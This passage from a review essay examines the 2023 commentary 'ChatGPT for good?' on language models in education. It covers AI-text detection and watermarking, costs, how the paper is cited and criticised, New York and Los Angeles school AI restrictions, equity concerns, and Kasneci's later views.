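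A watermark is a pattern that the model's operator adds to text as the model produces it. In the method of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which the paper cites, the software uses each preceding word to divide the vocabulary into two lists and slightly favours words from one of them. Readers don't notice, but a program that knows the rule can count the favoured words. If the lists are equally long, about 100 of every 200 words in an unmarked text will come from the favoured list. A count of 130 would be more than four standard deviations above that, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. A student can avoid the watermark by choosing a model whose operator doesn't add one, or weaken it by rewriting the text. The other watermarking study in the paper, by Gu and colleagues, is about marking a model so that its owner can recognise it, which doesn't help a teacher check an essay.

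Detectors have improved enough to be useful in research. Contractor and Reyes ran their students' essays through one called Pangram. It flagged 85.7% of the text by students who had mainly let ChatGPT write for them, 21.3% of the text by students who had used it as a helper, mainly to explain concepts, and 6.6% of the text by students who were not allowed to use AI. The 6.6% is not a rate of false accusations, because it is a share of text rather than of students, and some of that text may come from students who used AI anyway. Pangram is accurate enough to compare groups but much less suitable for deciding whether one student cheated, especially as the students allowed to use ChatGPT had no reason to disguise it.

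Kasneci and colleagues expected detectors to provide "additional support" but thought the long-term solution was to teach in ways that encourage creative, evidence-based use of the models. They were right to doubt that detection could be relied on. *Why using AI as a Learning Coach can Improve Education* (2026), a Machine Learning for Science commentary by Fütterer, Trautwein and colleagues, still describes the work of students who think for themselves as indistinguishable from that of students who leave it to AI.

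Redesigned teaching has less support as a solution. In one of the six steering experiments, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but didn't raise their exam scores. The 2023 paper also omits the most obvious remedy, a supervised exam. On ALEKS, students rushed through word problems in unsupervised placement tests, but the time they spent returned to normal under supervision. *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* (2024) recommends in-person exams for courses that mainly test factual knowledge, and assignments that assume students will use AI for other courses. A supervised exam shows what students know, but it comes too late to make up for the practice they skipped.

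### What models cost schools

In section 4.7, Kasneci and colleagues worry that maintaining language models could be a financial burden for schools. Their remedies include fine-tuning open models, sharing cloud computers, finding partners to help pay, and saving the model for "high-value educational tasks". These remedies made sense if a school had to run its own adapted model, but most schools never needed to.

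The price of using a model of a given ability has since fallen steeply. A school's bill will not fall as fast if the school moves to newer models or its students ask more questions, but reserving the model for important tasks makes much less sense than it did.

Adapting a model has also become simpler. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutors for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test. Each AI tutor consisted of a model and two prompts, one for planning lessons and one for talking to the student. Students gained as much from the AI tutors as from the human ones, within a margin of 0.25 standard deviations. By June 2025, around 80% of pupils in the Chinese county, where annual output per person is just under $6,000, were using AI tools they had chosen themselves.

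The remaining costs are mostly for people and equipment. Some universities pay for premium chatbots for all their students. In the Turkish mathematics experiment, every student with AI needed a laptop, and a teacher and another member of staff watched each class to stop students from opening other websites. Teachers also supplied a solution and notes on common mistakes for each of the 57 practice problems, which covered about 15% of one semester's mathematics in three grades. A full semester would need about 380 sets of notes at that rate. Current models can solve such problems, so teachers could skip the solutions, but someone still has to know which mistakes students tend to make.

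## How the paper has been cited, used and criticised

"ChatGPT for good?" is among the most cited works in research on AI in education, but its citation count depends on the database. Google Scholar counts references from almost any scholarly text it finds on the web, including preprints and theses. Scopus and Web of Science mainly count references from selected journals, conference proceedings and books, and Scopus covers more social science journals of the two. Bobrowicz, López-Pernas and colleagues write in *Prospects in the field of learning and individual differences* that Dimensions covers more than Scopus or Web of Science. Databases may also differ on whether they count references to the EdArXiv preprint as citations of the journal article.

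Citation counts can differ greatly between databases. An article by Cotton and colleagues about cheating with ChatGPT had 597 citations in Web of Science on 29 March 2025, according to *From Early Growth to Conceptual Formation* (Alsulami, Dajam and colleagues, 2026). Five weeks later it had 916 in Scopus, according to *Generative AI in Education* (2025). New citations in those five weeks probably explain only a small part of the gap.

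*Generative AI in Education* maps the 49 works cited at least 40 times in a set of 3,808 journal articles collected from Scopus on 4 May 2025. "ChatGPT for good?" is one of them. Its total citation count must be much higher than 40, because the set excludes conference papers, reviews and book chapters, and researchers have kept citing the paper since.

Alsulami and colleagues drew a similar map from 959 open-access articles on generative AI in higher education. They name the paper as one of four prominent examples, along with work by Dwivedi, Tlili, Baidoo-Anu and their colleagues. Neither map gives it an exact rank. The paper is not among the most cited articles in either study, probably because one team excluded reviews and editorials, which may have ruled out a commentary, and the other accepted only open-access articles.

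The paper did not stand out at first. Zheltukhina, Sergeeva and colleagues (2024), in *A bibliometric analysis of publications on ChatGPT in education*, examined 82 publications from Scopus and listed the 20 works those publications cited most. Two citations were enough to make the list, but Kasneci et al. (2023) was not on it. Zheltukhina and colleagues submitted their article in September 2023, so many of the 82 publications must have been in preparation before Kasneci et al. came out.

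### Why researchers cite it so much

The paper's early date probably helped it gain citations. In *Topics and Trends of Using ChatGPT in Education* (2026), which covers 2,798 documents from Web of Science, those from 2023 have the most citations. The field then grew quickly, so many later papers could cite the early ones. Publications tripled between 2023 and 2024 in that study and rose more than fourfold in *Generative AI in Education*. Wu, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT Revolution in Education*, report an increase of 467%, or nearly sixfold. The measured growth depends on the database and the search terms.

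None of them tests why this paper did well. Its date can't be the whole explanation, because Scopus had 465 articles on the subject from 2023, and most of them are not among the 49 works on the map.

The other likely reasons are inferences. The paper covers everyone from primary pupils to professional trainees, so authors can use it whether they are writing about nurses or nine-year-olds. Its twelve numbered challenges make it easy to cite for a particular risk. Once a paper is well known, authors also see it in other people's reference lists and may cite it partly for that reason.

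### How other authors use it

Other authors cite "ChatGPT for good?" as background, as a source on risks, or as evidence that ChatGPT has some effect. It is a reasonable source for background and risks but a poor one for effects, because Kasneci and colleagues didn't measure any.

*Generative AI in Education* uses Kasneci et al. as background, calling the paper "a balanced discussion" of opportunities and challenges. The phrase fairly describes the contents, because the paper gives more space to the challenges than to the proposed uses, but it could mislead readers into thinking that the authors had weighed the evidence on both sides.

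Other authors cite the paper, usually alongside several other sources, after a list of concerns such as inaccuracy, bias and opaque reasoning. The paper discusses those concerns but does not show how common or serious each one is.

Zheltukhina and colleagues go further, citing Kasneci and colleagues for the claim that ChatGPT "can enhance research skills" by offering information and resources on a subject and presenting research topics. In the original passage, which is about university students, Kasneci and colleagues write that language models can "assist in the development of research skills" by providing information and "hinting at unexplored aspects" of a topic, which can help students understand and analyse the material.

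Kasneci and colleagues proposed a use for language models in general. They gave no source for it and reported no measurement of anyone's research skills. Although its wording is close, the later article presents the proposal as a property of ChatGPT and cites the paper for it, so a reader could easily assume that somebody had tested it. Both versions use "can", so this is not a flagrant misquotation, but it is still a poor use of the source. It would be more accurate to say that Kasneci and colleagues suggested ChatGPT might help students develop research skills.

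### Objections to the paper

The paper's optimism is easy to criticise. Kasneci and colleagues call language models a "transformative technology" and say twice that they could "revolutionize" teaching. They even suggest that bias and misuse, if the teacher handles them sensibly, can help teach students early on about the risks of AI. In their defence, they describe the optimism as their own and attach conditions to it, and a commentary is meant to argue for a view. The optimism does more harm when other authors repeat the claims without the conditions.

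A more serious objection is that the evidence is thin, because the studies cited in "ChatGPT for good?" mostly tested what the models could produce. The best reply is that the authors asked for better evidence themselves. They call for "systematic and rigorous empirical research" before they discuss any studies, and make similar requests in the section on unknowns, the pages on user interfaces and the conclusion. Kasneci also told TUM in February 2023 that researchers "must deliver more robust conclusions" about the effects on learning. So it would be unfair to say the authors hid the gap. But they present most of the uses as things that models "can" do and seldom say which ones nobody had studied, so a teacher can't tell from their general calls for research which proposals to distrust.

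The paper also says little about how people learn. It doesn't explain why reading a model's summary should improve a student's understanding, or when it might do the opposite. It cites Gavriel Salomon, an educational psychologist known for separating what people can do with a tool from what they retain after using it, but only to note that theorists have long studied how to bring new tools into teaching. His distinction would have helped the authors sort their proposals. They do ask for research on students' learning processes and for a new educational theory of language models, and nine pages leave little room for theory, but they didn't need a new theory to ask whether students would remember anything after using a model.

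A smaller problem is the phrase "learning style". As one remedy for lack of adaptability, Kasneci and colleagues suggest adapting a model's output using data on a student's "learning style, prior knowledge, and performance". The popular theory of learning styles holds that some people learn best from pictures, for instance, and others from words. To test it, researchers have to teach both kinds of learner in both ways and see whether each does better with the matching format. Few well-designed experiments have found that they do.

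The phrase is one example in brackets, and the remedy works just as well without it. It is sensible to adapt to prior knowledge and performance, and the Taiwanese programming course that raised test scores chose exercises according to how students had been working. But a school that followed the advice literally would collect personal data of little value. The idea also persists in *Generative AI in Education*, which suggests that "visual learners" may engage more with software that generates images.

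Some criticism concerns the field as a whole. According to the same study, much of the research maps trends, challenges and adoption, and too little develops theory. *Topics and Trends of Using ChatGPT in Education* describes the early research as mostly discussion and observation, with empirical studies coming later. Both descriptions fit the 2023 commentary, but neither is specifically about it. The criticism of badly controlled ChatGPT experiments isn't about the commentary either, because most of those experiments came later.

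### School bans

Kasneci and colleagues mention New York City's ban on ChatGPT only in passing, as a result of the difficulty of recognising machine-written text, and don't say whether it was a good idea. Kasneci criticised the ban in the TUM interview of 7 February 2023, calling it "the wrong way" and "the easy way out". She argued that the tools would stay and improve, and that people had to learn to use them constructively. She compared the worries about homework to earlier worries about Wikipedia, and said that if a program can write the answers to an exam, "this also says something about the quality of the exam itself".

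New York's ban put ChatGPT on a list of restricted websites that also included YouTube and Netflix, but schools could request access for staff and students, David Banks, then the city's schools chancellor, wrote in Chalkbeat on 18 May 2023. In the same article he dropped the policy, saying that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for students and teachers. He now encouraged schools to explore it, according to Education Week (2023). His main reason was that students would work in a world where they needed to understand generative AI. "ChatGPT for good?" makes a similar argument, but that is no evidence that Banks had read it.

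Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT shortly before New York did (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), but it also relented. Before September 2026, students there could use approved AI tools if they were at least 13, had taken a digital citizenship course and had reviewed the district's rules, according to K-12 Dive.

On 2 September 2026, both districts tightened their rules again. Los Angeles restricted all student access to generative AI for the 2026–27 school year while it reviews how schools use it. New York announced a one-year moratorium up to 8th grade, which covers nearly 600,000 children, or two-thirds of its students. The details are in the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026):

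- Up to 50,000 high school students can take part in five pilots, always under the supervision of a trained teacher. In one of them, mathematics students get step-by-step coaching from a program that asks them to explain their reasoning, for at most 20 minutes a week.
- All high school students can take two 45-minute lessons a year on AI and its risks.
- Teachers can still use approved tools to plan lessons.
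- The city makes exceptions for assistive technology for students with disabilities, for multilingual learners and for career programmes such as computer science.

This policy differs in kind from the one Kasneci criticised. New York restricted one website in 2023, largely because of cheating, but in 2026 it restricted a whole category of software because it wants children to "wrestle with tough problems on their own", as Mayor Zohran Mamdani put it. The experiments on over-reliance give that concern some support, although many involved older students.

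The moratorium rules out the uses Kasneci and colleagues proposed for elementary pupils, such as having a model correct their grammar or explain a hard text. In high schools, the city's rules are closer to the paper's conditions, which include privacy standards and constant human guidance. The exceptions for disabled and multilingual students match two of the uses in the paper.

It is unclear whether a ban can work. In Klein's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026), Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, says that generative AI is now part of so many products that it is hard to separate out. Canva and PowerPoint use it to help with layouts, and Google shows AI summaries above its search results. Los Angeles has told students not to interact with those summaries, but they can hardly avoid reading them. Lee thinks that in practice the districts will turn off chatbots and tools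 that write essays or solve problems for students.

Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who leads a group urging caution about AI in schools, called it "a lazy argument" to give up on a ban because AI is everywhere. She thinks restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features from their products. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor, also sees a good case for switching off the most problematic tools, but told Klein she would rather let schools or communities decide than have one rule for a huge district.

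Clancy is right that an imperfect ban can still be worthwhile. A bigger weakness of a ban is that students do their homework at home, where a school's rules have little force. The heavy exam losses in the Chinese county were associated with pupils' own use of AI on homework. New York plans to study the effects of its moratorium, but unless it can compare its students with similar ones who kept access, it will struggle to tell how the policy affected their learning.

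### Equity and fair access

In the February 2023 interview, Kasneci said that ChatGPT could lead to "greater educational equity". Her reasons were that anyone with internet access could learn from it, regardless of the quality of schools in their country, and that it could help people who find writing difficult, for instance because of a disability.

Kasneci and colleagues warn that most research on language models is in English, which could make education easier for English speakers than for everyone else. They also say governments may need to intervene so that poorer schools can afford the technology. They write that without fair access, it "may seriously widen the education gap like no other technology before it".

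The two statements are compatible, since a tool can help disadvantaged students who have it and leave those without it further behind. But the interview, which TUM published under a headline about greater equity, mentions only one of the conditions, an internet connection. A teacher who read only the interview would have got a more optimistic view than the paper gives.

Both the interview and the paper treat inequality mainly as a matter of access to the technology. By 2026, Kasneci was also worried about how students use it. She told the German education magazine *didacta* (issue 2/2026) that students with strong prior knowledge and a supportive environment are more likely to use AI productively, while those who lack the basics may be more tempted to let it do the work, according to *Between Hype and Reality*, a summary of the interview by the TUM Center for Educational Technologies. If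 so, giving every student the same chatbot could widen the gap. She also noted that many schools lack devices and stable networks, so access still matters.

In a more hopeful study from her own group, Bühler, Bueno and Kasneci analysed more than 23,000 interactions with a free AI system that comments on students' writing. According to TUM, students who revised their texts after the feedback improved them modestly, and the weakest writers improved the most. This suggests that feedback can help students who are behind, but weak first drafts also have the most room for improvement, and a better second draft shows improved performance on one task, which does not prove learning. The result also applies only to students who made the effort to revise.

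### Kasneci's later views

Kasneci has become more specific about how students should use AI, and more cautious. In February 2023 she advised teachers to "try out these tools" and discover them with their students while waiting for better research. In another early interview, with the Bavarian broadcaster BR24, she said ChatGPT would be a "gamechanger" for education but needed close examination.

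In the 2026 *didacta* interview she said that AI had not yet changed everyday school life as radically as the public debate suggests. She wanted schools to move from the unstructured use of public chatbots to software designed around how people learn. Without such software, she warned, students could skip important steps in learning, which she called "skill skipping", and hand over their thinking to AI before they understand the subject. For example, students should learn to write an essay before they ask an AI system for feedback, according to the TUM Center for Educational Technologies.

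That advice is more useful than the 2023 paper's remedies for over-reliance, because teachers can use it to decide when to bring in the model. It is also hard to reconcile with some of the uses in the paper, such as giving university students outlines to organise their thoughts before they write.

However, she still does not support banning AI for younger children. In March 2025, TUM announced a three-year project, with her as scientific lead, for 650 socially disadvantaged children at 70 partner schools. The children start learning to use AI responsibly and critically as early as third grade, and the project also uses AI tools to improve their writing. In New York, third graders would have to wait six years to join even the pilots, unless an exception applies to them.
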